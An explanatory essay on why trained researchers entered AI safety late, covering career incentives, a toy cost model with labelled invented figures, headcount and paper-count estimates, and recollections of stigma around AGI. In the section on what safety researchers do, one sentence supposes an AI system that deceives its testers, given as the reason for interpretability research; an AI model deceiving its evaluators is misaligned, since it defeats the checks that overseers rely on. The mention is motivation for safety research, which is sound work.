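# How career incentives shaped who worked on AI safety and when

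## What does an AI research career reward, and how does that steer the choice of topic?

AI safety is research meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A handful of people began doing it around 2000, and the field stayed small for most of the years since. Most AI researchers come from machine learning (ML), the discipline of building programs that learn from data, but few people in AI safety during that time had trained as ML researchers. The field grew quickly in the 2020s.

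One explanation for this timing is that trained researchers stayed away from AI safety when working on it would have meant losing publications, jobs or the respect of colleagues, and came once that was no longer true. Another is that for a long time AI systems could do little that looked dangerous, and then they could do a great deal. Both may be true. Judging how much each contributed requires knowing what an AI research career rewards.

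### What AI safety researchers do

People in the field disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the broadest definition, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on biased algorithms and privacy. They also show that many researchers and organisations use the term more narrowly, for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. The puzzle about timing concerns this narrower group, who do the work because of the danger they see in very capable AI. Some are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task a person can, and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

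Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. A system that does what its user wants can still help that user do harm. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) treats alignment as narrower than safe AI development as a whole, which also covers misuse.

In mechanistic interpretability, one kind of AI safety project, a researcher examines the computations a trained model performs between input and output and tries to work out which of them cause its answers. Tests of behaviour alone might miss a system that deceives its testers. Someone who knows the procedure inside the model has a better chance of predicting what it will do in a situation nobody has tried.

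The other example is debate, a method for supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. An AI system gives an answer and defends it against challenges from a second system, often a copy of the first. A person who could not have checked the answer alone then judges which side won. Researchers can test such methods by picking a subject in which the model does better than the supervisor but worse than an expert. They call this sandwiching. The supervisor tries to get the model to behave well, and the expert scores the result.

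An interpretability project is more attractive than a debate experiment to someone building a career. Delaney and colleagues observe that interpretability suits universities because it does not need the largest models and lends itself to papers. A debate experiment needs human judges, experts and a model good enough to be worth supervising, and no such model existed for much of the field's history.

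### The career ladder and its judges

An academic career in AI depends on a series of judgements, nearly all made by established researchers in the field. It usually starts with a PhD, a research degree that takes roughly five or six years in the United States. A committee of professors decides whom to admit based on grades, letters of recommendation and earlier research. After that, the supervisor matters most. Supervisors often pay their students from their own grants, suggest or approve the topic, and write the recommendation letter that every employer reads. Students whose supervisors think AI safety is a waste of time can look for another supervisor or do the work in their own time.

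An AI research career also rewards published papers. In most sciences the papers that count appear in journals, but in ML they appear at a few large conferences, the best known being NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Several anonymous reviewers, themselves mostly ML researchers, score each submission, and a more senior researcher uses the scores to decide whether to accept it. Reviewers can hold a topic back without disliking it, because they tend to look for a theorem or a better result on a standard test, and a paper about a problem that no system yet shows may offer neither.

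With a PhD and a list of accepted papers, a researcher can apply for a faculty post. A hiring committee reads the recommendation letters and publication record and listens to a talk. In the American system, a new professor has about six years to earn tenure, a post that the university can hardly take away. During those years, funding panels decide which of the professor's projects to pay for. When the professor comes up for tenure, senior researchers at other universities write confidential opinions on whether the candidate leads their area.

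The alternative is a company job, perhaps at a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models), such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Research managers do the hiring there, and they value both papers and skill in building systems. Researchers then answer to an employer that has its own view of which results are useful and which can be shared outside the company.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a discipline affect what its members read, who works with whom and which norms they apply when they evaluate research. A topic outside those boundaries has few competent reviewers and few senior people who can write a letter about it. Researchers' dependence on these evaluators changes over their careers. A first-year student has years before the job market and little to lose yet. An untenured professor's whole career depends on a single tenure decision.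 A tenured professor still wants grants and good students but will keep the post regardless. A philosopher or self-taught programmer who takes up AI safety never has to satisfy these evaluators.

### A simple model of entry

Call it entry when a researcher moves into AI safety as a full-time job or main focus. A crude model is enough to see how the ladder might delay it. A researcher enters when

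concern + new money > switching cost + career penalty.

Concern is the value the researcher personally puts on working on the problem. New money is what a grant or salary adds. The switching cost is the one-time loss of time, skills and output from any change of topic, even to a fashionable one. The career penalty is the jobs, publications and standing the researcher expects to lose by working on this particular topic. Adding these up requires a common unit, such as the months of salary a person would give up to gain or avoid each of them.

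The penalty is exposure multiplied by discount. Exposure is how much the person still stands to lose from other people's judgement, and the discount is how heavily those people mark the topic down. The discount rises with stigma, which is the loss of colleagues' respect for holding a view or working on a topic, however good the work is.

All the figures in the following table are invented. The three researchers have the same concern about AI and differ only in career stage.

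| Invented figures, in months of salary | PhD student | Untenured professor | Tenured professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Switching cost | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Career penalty | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| Total cost of entry | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| Outcome with no grant | enters | stays out, 14 short | stays out, 4 short |
| Outcome with a grant worth 5 | enters | stays out, 9 short | enters |
| Outcome with no grant, discount down by three quarters | enters | enters | stays out, 1 short |

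Tenured professors find it hard to switch topics because their students and grants are tied to the old one. Untenured professors have fewer such ties, but switching is a much greater risk to their careers.

From this come three predictions that the history of the field can bear out or contradict.

1. Outsiders, students and the secure enter first. An outsider's penalty is close to zero and a student's total cost is low. Among professors, the tenured one enters as soon as concern passes 14, while the untenured one waits until it passes 24.

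2. Grants move the people who are already near the threshold. In the table the grant brings in the tenured professor only. The student would have come without it, so for the student its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, is nil. A funder who counted every recipient as a recruit would overstate what the money did.

3. A fall in stigma moves people in mid-career, those with a position to lose and no security yet. Since the penalty is exposure times discount, any given drop in the discount saves the most for whoever has the most exposure. Cutting it by three quarters takes 15 months off the untenured professor's cost and only 3 off the tenured professor's.

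Anyone who chooses the model's numbers after the fact can fit it to almost anything. The model is useful for its predictions about who entered the field first and when. If tenured professors stayed away from AI safety just as long as untenured ones with the same opinions, fear for their careers probably wasn't what kept people out.

The order in which researchers moved into AI safety doesn't show whether stigma fell, because rising concern could produce the same order. If AI systems improve and everyone's concern rises by the same amount each year, students will cross the threshold first, tenured professors next and untenured professors last, even if stigma stays the same. Separating the two explanations requires knowing whether mid-career researchers moved after their judges' attitudes changed or after AI systems acquired new abilities, but an impressive new system may well bring both changes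 in the same month. The career penalty may also lower concern itself, if people talk themselves out of a worry because acting on it could hurt their careers. In the model, every willing researcher finds a post, but in practice that depends on somebody hiring.

### What it takes to move a scientist

The best measurements of how hard it is for scientists to change topic come from biology and medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large public funder, runs open competitions in which scientists propose their own ideas. It also issues requests for applications, which set aside money for proposals on a stated subject. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic by a given amount.

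To measure the change, Myers used an algorithm that scores how similar two documents are by the topics they share, with more weight on rare ones, and compared each scientist's past papers with the text of each call. This gave about 20.2 million scientist-call pairs, with roughly 140,000 potential applicants. The scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800. More funding attracts competitors, and expecting competitors discourages scientists from applying, so Myers estimated how many each scientist would have expected and held that number constant. Myers could then estimate how much extra money raises the chance of applying by as much as a given increase in topic similarity does.

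Moving scientists to new topics turned out to be expensive. In the abstract of an early version, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in research funds (not salary), or an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is also a small change in topic. The online appendix gives the example of a scientist whose last paper reported a trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Possible next projects, spaced one standard deviation apart, are a dengue vaccine trial in the same animals, a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses, all of which are still virology. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, adds that being in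 the top percentile of similarity to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Some of that money may compensate scientists for taking an unattractive topic rather than for moving far from their own work. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps, areas in which the agency had no active grants, and scientists may have had reasons for avoiding those areas. If so, the estimate mixes what the entry model calls switching cost with something closer to a career penalty. The extra expense may still be sensible, because Myers found in the published version that the productivity of the scientists who pursue targeted grants may more than make up for it.

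Factors other than money can also draw researchers into a field. Myers cites research by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, which found that researchers from neighbouring fields moved in after scientists died prematurely. They may have done so because there was less competition or because there were fewer gatekeepers. The gatekeeper explanation is the more relevant one for AI safety, since it would mean that the people who judge a topic can keep others out of it without any change in the science or the funding.

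Data on PhD admissions help test the invented table's assumption that students can easily change topics. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied all 171,347 PhD applications to one large public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to enter a different field from their previous degree. After controlling for grades, test scores, demographic characteristics and the selectivity of the programme, the average change of field was associated with a 0.80 percentage point lower chance of admission, against a baseline of 15.0%. This relative drop of 5.3% is about the same as that associated with a grade average 0.06 points lower on the American four-point scale.

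Changing field this early therefore carries a small penalty, and it continues after admission. At any given time, the average student who had changed field was 10.7% less likely to graduate than one who had not, though they had about as many publications and citations. Xiang and colleagues also found signs that a letter from a researcher in the new field removes around three quarters of the admissions penalty. That result was statistically significant under two of their three measures of distance, but not under the main one. If it holds, support from one established researcher in the new field helps a student a good deal, and a young field has few such researchers. These students moved between disciplines, so their path is more like that of a physics graduate entering AI safety than that of an ML student who picks an unusual thesis topic.

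Changing topic looks less attractive for a young researcher who already has a specialty. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that when a researcher's specialization rises by one standard deviation, each paper receives about 25% more citations, and that this bonus shrinks over the career. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* similarly reports that the most productive scientists change topic less than others do in the first twelve years of a career, and more than others do later. Cause and effect could run either way there, because a young scientist whose project is failing has good reason to try another. Still, both findings fit the idea that changing topic does more harm to a career before the researcher has a secure job. They also cast some doubt on the invented table, which showed the tenured professor losing the most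 by switching, because a senior researcher may lose fewer citations by leaving a specialty than a junior one does.

### Pay, risk and the hope of a great result

The model puts concern and money on the same scale, as if people would trade one for the other. Scientists do appear to make trades of this kind. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Scott Stern (2004) asked whether they accept lower wages for jobs that let them take part in science, roughly the freedom to pursue research and publish it. Comparing wages across different people would mislead, because the most able tend to get both the freedom and the high salary. Stern therefore compared the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist had received before accepting one. Among offers to the same person, the more scientific jobs paid less, even when all the offers came from employers outside universities. This finding depended critically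 on comparing offers made to the same person.

People who will give up salary to do the research they care about might also do so for a cause such as AI safety. But scientists who accept a lower salary do so partly to have an audience of peers, and a researcher who values that audience has a reason to stay with the questions those peers respect.

A researcher also weighs the chance that a project fails. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, built a network of chemicals from 6,455,756 abstracts of biomedical articles, linking two chemicals whenever one article dealt with both. Of the links that appeared between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% repeated one already in the literature, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% brought in a new chemical.

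Among published papers, the more novel ones were cited more. Papers that only repeated known links averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. A project seeking a new link would therefore match a safe project's average citations if it were 76% as likely to succeed (8.38 ÷ 11.00). For a new chemical, the figure is 65%. Foster and colleagues think real projects of this kind succeed less often than that, so safe projects get more citations on average. This is plausible, but they could not measure the success rate because failed projects leave no article to count.

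The shares of safe and risky work hardly moved between 1983 and 2008, even though the number of unexplored links for every known one rose from 22 to 188. Most of those unexplored links were surely worthless, and the comparison with AI is loose. Still, the pattern suggests that a field can gain new questions for decades while its members choose topics much as before, which weakens the view that researchers simply go where the open problems are.

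Foster and colleagues argue that scientists still take risks because they hope for an extraordinary result. They looked at the winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry and found that the winners' articles contained more novel links than the typical article. A later study, *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024), found that winners were already more innovative than comparable scientists before they won, and that the gap did not widen afterwards. The entry model leaves out this hope of an extraordinary result as a motive. An ambitious ML researcher with no particular fear of AI might take up a neglected problem because nobody famous has solved it yet.

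### How far this carries over to AI

Switching costs are probably lower in ML than in the biomedical sciences, where, as Myers notes, a single piece of laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. An ML researcher who changes topic keeps the same computers, programming tools and most of the same mathematics, and a failed attempt at a conference paper wastes months, while a failed vaccine project may waste years. Within AI safety, interpretability is close to ordinary ML and so is much easier to move into than the abstract theory of how an ideal agent should reason, which occupied part of the early field.

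The effect of grant money in biology probably doesn't carry over well to ML either. A biologist's main alternative to one NIH grant is often another NIH grant, but an ML researcher can often leave for a company salary well above anything a university pays, so a grant of the same size has less influence.

The largest gap in these studies is that none measured what happens to a scientist who takes up a question that colleagues find silly. A chemist who tests an untried link takes a respectable risk, and the NIH had endorsed every topic in Myers's data by setting money aside for it. If ML researchers could change topic more easily than biologists can, and still kept away from AI safety for years in its early history, the ordinary difficulty of switching is unlikely to be the main reason. Either they were not worried about AI, or they expected that acting on the worry would hurt their standing.

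## How many people worked on AI safety, and when did they enter?

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so every figure for the size of the field is an estimate. The most detailed estimates come from Stephen McAleese, who lists the organisations that work on AI safety and estimates the staff of each in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half-time count as one. For 2022, McAleese estimated about 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as governance, policy and advocacy. For 2025, the figures were about 600 and 500.

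McAleese also reconstructed the figures for 2010 to 2025 and fitted exponential curves to the technical side, which gave annual growth of 21% in FTEs and 24% in organisations. At 21% a year, the number of FTEs doubles every 3.6 years and grows nearly sevenfold in a decade.

Some of the rise between the two counts comes from looking harder. The 2022 table held 20 technical organisations. The 2025 list has 70 entries, and about 40 of those carry a founding date of 2022 or earlier, so they were already there to find the first time. (The 2022 total did include some 80 people under "other", who may have worked at some of them.)

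### Reconstructing the early years

McAleese built the 2025 list by searching the web, partly with an AI research tool, then guessed each organisation's size intuitively from its team page, LinkedIn presence and published work. This method is rough but workable for the present. McAleese had no such evidence for past years, so the model uses each organisation's present size for every year since it opened.

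Google DeepMind shows how much this matters. The company dates from 2010 and has 30 technical safety FTEs on the list, so in the model it has 30 in every year from 2010 on. Suppose instead that it began with one safety researcher and added others at a steady rate until it had 30 in 2025. Its figure for 2015 would be

1 + 29 × 5/15 ≈ 11.

The model's figure for DeepMind alone is then 19 people too high, in a year when its total for the whole field is only about 50. A reader who was around the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people researching existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that the model's number was too high. Assuming the same straight-line growth for all five entries that existed by 2015 lowers the total to about 25, which fits the reader's memory.

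If the early figures are too high, the fitted growth rate is too low. Going from 30 people in 2015 to 600 in 2025 requires growth of 35% a year, a doubling every 2.3 years. McAleese's 2022 model, unlike the newer one, let each organisation grow linearly, and it produced 28% a year. The newer method also dates people's entry too early, because it counts all 40 of Anthropic's listed researchers from 2021, the year the company opened, regardless of when they joined.

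Growth may not have followed a smooth curve. Other estimates of the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety are about 30 for 2017 (estimated retrospectively in 2022), about 50 for 2020 and fewer than 100 for 2021. Estimates for 2022 range from about 100 to McAleese's 300. Different people made these estimates using different definitions, so the changes from one estimate to the next aren't very reliable. Still, they suggest growth of roughly 20% a year up to 2020, then at least a doubling in two years.

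The founding dates support the same conclusion without any assumption about staff numbers, since 54 of the 70 organisations listed were founded in 2021 or later. A list compiled in 2025 tends to miss organisations that opened early and have since closed. This exaggerates the difference between the two periods, but probably doesn't account for all of it.

### Who the lists leave out

The 2025 list counts 15 technical FTEs at OpenAI, 30 at DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. One reader found the DeepMind and Anthropic numbers surprisingly small, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had at least 40 people. The list counts 10 FTEs at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there estimated the true figure at about 18. The same researcher pointed out that many academics work mostly or entirely on safety without belonging to an organisation labelled as a safety group, and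 that the list left out most Chinese groups.

On the non-technical side, some errors inflate the count instead. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge is listed with 25 FTEs, but someone there guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very capable AI.

The 1,100 total for 2025 is probably too low. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the total covers only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, and estimates the real number at "a few thousand people". Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has likewise put the number working on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, at "thousands rather than tens of thousands". Neither estimate comes with a published calculation.

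In December 2022, the same charity estimated the number of technical FTEs in three ways, and the results show how uncertain such counts are. A database of organisations gave an average of 196, and an adjusted version of McAleese's list gave 267. A third method, which tried to include relevant work across academic computer science, gave 580, with a 90% range from 125 to 1,848. The charity combined the three and added governance work to reach a total of about 400, with a range of 200 to 1,000. Its previous figure had been 300, and it attributed the increase to a better estimate, not a notable influx of researchers, so a rise in such figures over time doesn't necessarily mean that the field grew.

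Company staff are the hardest to count from outside. In *State of AI Report 2022*, Benaich and Hogarth (2022) estimated that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI labs, up from fewer than 100 in the previous year's report. McAleese also estimated 300 that year, but for technical safety researchers worldwide, with only about 10 each at DeepMind and OpenAI. The two counts can't both be right under one definition. The direction of the change Benaich and Hogarth reported is more useful than its size. They published in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so if their estimates are even roughly right, the companies were already hiring safety researchers quickly by then.

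The most recent company figures are a rough estimate from March 2026 by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

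That is more than three times what McAleese's lists show for the same companies, even with governance staff included. A few months of hiring could explain a little of the gap, but more of it probably comes from a broader use of the word "safety". Inside a company, the word can also cover content moderation and preventing misuse, and Olson's column apparently doesn't define it. Company numbers can also fall. Fortune (2024) reported an exodus of AGI safety researchers from OpenAI.

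### Counting papers

Papers carry dates, so they are a better guide to timing than staff lists. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in research activity from 2015 on. Beyond that, estimates depend on how broadly one defines AI safety.

The broadest definition of AI safety comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO found no accepted standard, so it wrote its own definition and refined it by having staff at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology label articles. A machine learning model then searched a very large collection of research for similar articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022, with growth of 315% over the period. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023, with growth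 of 312%. Both rates come to about 33% a year. Safety made up only about 2% of AI research in both periods because the rest of AI was growing too.

These totals include a lot of work by people with no particular interest in very capable AI. Prominent clusters include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data).

Narrower counts at the main ML conferences show a much sharper change. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to the middle of 2026, and classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. The share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with an especially large rise between 2023 and 2024. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers a different set of conferences, found 34 safety papers (0.5%) in 2020 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. The number of safety papers grew 38-fold and their share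 13-fold, so the conferences must have grown about threefold. Most of the increase therefore comes from a shift in what the conferences accept, and a smaller part comes from the general expansion of AI.

Work on AI ethics did not grow in the same way, and its share in *Whose Safety?* stays between 5% and 7% throughout. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship on 6,442 safety and ethics papers and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. Co-authorship is only indirect evidence about careers, but this pattern makes it unlikely that large numbers of safety authors came from ethics.

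In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at the three main conferences had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with full text available had one. The number of papers without such a connection therefore rose from 4 to about 800. The search missed some connections, perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, but too few to change the result much. Most of the growth came from people whom a count based on a list of safety organisations would miss.

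Safety staff grew by 21% a year, while the number of ML papers has doubled roughly every two years, or 41% a year. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) also reports that both papers and authors in AI have risen steadily, with papers rising faster after 2015. Yet safety's share at conferences has grown. The slower staff growth and the rising conference share can both be true if the dedicated organisations grew more slowly than AI did while ML researchers elsewhere took up safety topics.

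It is much less clear whether those researchers entered AI safety in the sense of making it their main work. Someone who writes one paper on tricking chatbots may write the next on something else. Others may not have changed topic at all. Adversarial robustness, which studies how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them, was the largest safety topic at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022. A classifier based on abstracts can't distinguish a newcomer from someone who has worked on robustness for years and has started calling it safety. Even so, researchers' willingness to use the label is relevant to whether it used to carry a penalty.

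### Disciplines, seniority and location

The head counts don't include what people studied, so their disciplines have to be inferred from their work. Agent foundations, the abstract theory of ideal agents, accounts for fewer than 20 of the 645 technical FTEs on McAleese's list, while research on language models and interpretability, both close to ordinary ML, accounts for far more. In *Whose Safety?*, 97.1% of the safety papers appeared at mainstream venues, where ML researchers review submissions. So by the mid-2020s most technical safety work was some form of ML, though the people doing it may have had degrees in other fields.

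*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) has the best information on who these people were. It reports a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, most of whom were under 30 and 84% of whom were men. About 18% were leading or helping to lead an organisation, but this is weak evidence of seniority because many of the organisations were new and small.

About 40% of the sample had been involved for two years or more, so around 60% had arrived since the spring of 2022. If the field grew by 21% a year and nobody left, people who had joined in the past two years would make up 32% of it. Reaching 60% would take growth of 58% a year, or high turnover. The sample may also overrepresent newcomers, because Berg and colleagues recruited almost everyone through a post on the online forum LessWrong, which an established ML professor with a safety project might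 never open.

MATS Research, which runs a fellowship (a paid, fixed-term training placement) for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees described the same shortage of experience, with many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them.

Papers are again the main evidence for location. ETO finds that 21% of its safety articles from 2019 to 2024 had authors at American organisations, 12% had authors at Chinese ones, 5% at German ones and 4% at British ones. Output grew by 66% in the United States and by 365% in China. The American share of the most cited articles is 30% and the Chinese share is 16%. These figures are based on the broad definition, show where authors work, and exclude articles published only in Chinese.

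The American share reportedly fell from 40% for 2017–2022 to 30% for 2018–2023 and 21% for 2019–2024. This is harder to believe, because each six-year window shares five years with the one before. The last two figures would also mean that the number of American articles fell from about 13,500 to 11,829 while American output was growing. A change in how the database records affiliations is a more likely cause than a change in where people work.

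### Four phases

The dates below are approximate, and the figures for people come from counts with different definitions.

| Years | People | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2014 | A handful at first, perhaps two dozen by the end, mostly at small dedicated institutes | Little activity before 2015 |
| 2015–2019 | At most 30 in 2015; about 30 full-time technical researchers in 2017 | A noticeable rise from 2015, but still 0.3% of the main ML conferences in 2019 |
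| 2020–2022 | About 50 technical researchers in 2020; between 100 and 300 in 2022, plus about 100 in non-technical work | 0.5% of conference papers in 2020, with robustness the largest topic |
| 2023–2026 | About 1,100 at dedicated organisations in 2025; possibly a few thousand in all | The steepest rise, between 2023 and 2024; 8.3% of the main ML conferences by 2026 |

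## Did concern about AI risk damage a researcher's reputation?

When AI safety had at most a few dozen researchers, anyone in AI who wanted to join them had to take AGI seriously in front of colleagues. During the 2000s, that alone often made a researcher look foolish.

### The low standing of AGI

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe". Heaven (2025) quoted the remark again in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article for MIT Technology Review, along with Legg's memory of "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences" when DeepMind was starting out. Legg told a similar story on *DeepMind: The Podcast* in February 2022, but about a period 10 to 12 years earlier, around the company's founding. He said people in the field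 would roll their eyes and walk away, and that some of them applied for jobs at DeepMind years later.

Both versions are memories, and a story of early mockery makes a founder look good now that his company is famous. But other people remember the period similarly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Heaven that AGI used to be a dirty word. Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, told Heaven that he had thought the idea loony. Ng's statement is more useful because he was one of the people who dismissed the idea. A magazine profile reposted by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis stalling on stage in August 2010 just before saying "AGI". The writer attributed this to the size of the ambition, but a pause is weak evidence for that.

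The field had some reason to be wary of anyone who promised human-level AI in 2005, because similar promises had already embarrassed it. Open Philanthropy (2016), the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, looked back at early forecasts by well-known scientists. In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within 10 years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music of real aesthetic value. In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. Simon's chess prediction took 40 years to come true, and Good's longest estimate ran out in 1989.

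Still, AGI research had some access to respectable institutions. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, Goertzel (2007) mentions giving a talk on AGI to researchers and engineers at Google. In the same year the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published his paper on human-level AGI, which Proulx (2007) summarised for a collection of notes on cognitive science. Goertzel also helped to set up an annual AGI conference in 2008, often timed to coincide with the big mainstream AI meetings, and told Heaven that more students came each year. Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and popularised the term AGI with him, finished a PhD on superintelligent machines in 2008. A researcher could evidently study AGI and publish on it, though doing so drew some eye-rolling.

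But Goertzel wanted to build AGI. Researchers who feared it had a harder case to make, because they had to persuade colleagues both that AGI was possible and that achieving it might be a catastrophe. Arguing that AGI is possible has since become much easier. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company said AGI was close and opened an institute to study what comes next.

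### A student in Montreal

David Krueger, now an ML professor at the University of Montreal, has described how one leading research group reacted to concern about AI risk. In late 2012, he took Geoffrey Hinton's online course on deep learning, the kind of ML that trains neural networks with many layers. He had thought human-level AI was probably a century away, but after the course he estimated a couple of decades. In 2013, he began a master's degree in Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio led one of the world's few strong deep learning groups.

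Krueger wanted to know whether the experts had good reasons not to worry about the risk of extinction, or whether they looked forward to AI replacing humanity. He found that they mostly hadn't thought about it. Over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI arrived, and Krueger answered that it would probably eat the Earth. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy, and they seemed surprised that he had a view on the matter at all.

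The argument moved to the group's mailing list after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published its first open letter on AI in early 2015. Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, had gone on Radio Canada to play down the danger, and he posted the interview to the list with an article criticising the letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists and that the institute's list of research priorities lacked urgency. Krueger wrote 21 of the thread's 66 replies, Bengio wrote 11, and other members of the group wrote the rest. In person, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent.

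Krueger remembers this as the start of a decade of arguing, in which at first virtually everyone he talked to mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. He wrote the account many years later, as a campaigner on AI risk, so its most reliable part is the emails, which date from the time. They are weaker evidence of a taboo than his memories are. In them, a student repeatedly contradicted the head of the laboratory in front of the whole group, and the head kept answering. Krueger even wrote in his first email that the study of these risks was quickly becoming a reputable science.

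Support from senior researchers helped less than one might expect. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the main AI textbook, began speaking publicly about the risk at a conference panel in 2013. People in Krueger's circles dismissed Russell as someone who did "good old-fashioned AI", a label for the methods that came before machine learning. Russell had as much standing as anyone in AI overall, but these researchers were replacing the older methods and didn't regard him as an authority on the new ones.

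By about 2016, Krueger noticed a change in how people reacted to his work. When he told strangers at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and described their own work on computer vision or another topic. He found this politeness strange, as if they wanted to change the subject without offending a member of a cult. Bengio had once thought the concern was nonsense, but now thought it was valid and that a few people should work on it, though more pressing problems came first.

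If stigma was the main barrier and open mockery faded around 2016, entry should have picked up soon afterwards, but the steep growth came only after 2020. The change in manners may not have meant much, since someone who was polite to Krueger at a poster session might still have voted against hiring him. Krueger later told Canadian members of parliament that extinction risk had been "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. His two accounts are compatible if colleagues accepted safety as a technical subject well before they accepted talk of extinction.

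### The reception of *Superintelligence*

Much of the Montreal argument followed from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI might far exceed human intelligence and that such a system could well destroy humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been making similar arguments since the early 2000s, but few AI researchers paid attention to him. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that he co-founded in 2000 and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

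Goertzel thinks Bostrom's book gave AGI "a stamp of acceptability". He says Bostrom put Yudkowsky's ideas in a form that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and many others in the technology industry would read, whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. He also credits the AGI conference and DeepMind's willingness to use the term "AGI", but admits he has little confidence that he knows what really happened.

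Krueger recalls that virtually all ML researchers at first resented the press coverage, which they saw as ignorant speculation, and dismissed the book as philosophy. The book could therefore raise the topic's standing among wealthy technologists while doing little for it among the people who review papers and sit on hiring committees. But the researchers felt they had to defend their field in public, so they began to discuss a subject they had previously ignored. *Opening Pandora's box*, a blog post from April 2015, asked whether some conversations about AGI ought to be suppressed.

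It is hard to say how much Bostrom contributed to the change. Russell had already spoken out, and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark joined him in a newspaper article a few months before Bostrom's book appeared. In October 2014, Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", which drew far more attention than the article had. Meanwhile, deep learning was improving quickly, and Google had bought DeepMind. AI safety research picked up from 2015, after all these events, so its timing can't show which mattered most.

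### What 97 researchers told Vael Gates

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and found the other five through recommendations. Random selection reached people who would never answer a survey on a safety forum, but some bias remained because researchers with no patience for the subject were probably less willing to give an interview.

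About 75% of the researchers said at some point that humanity would build AGI, a term defined only loosely in the interviews. Of these, 32% (about 24% of the whole sample) gave a date within 50 years. Another 22% of the sample thought it would never happen, most often because they couldn't see how current progress would lead to AGI.

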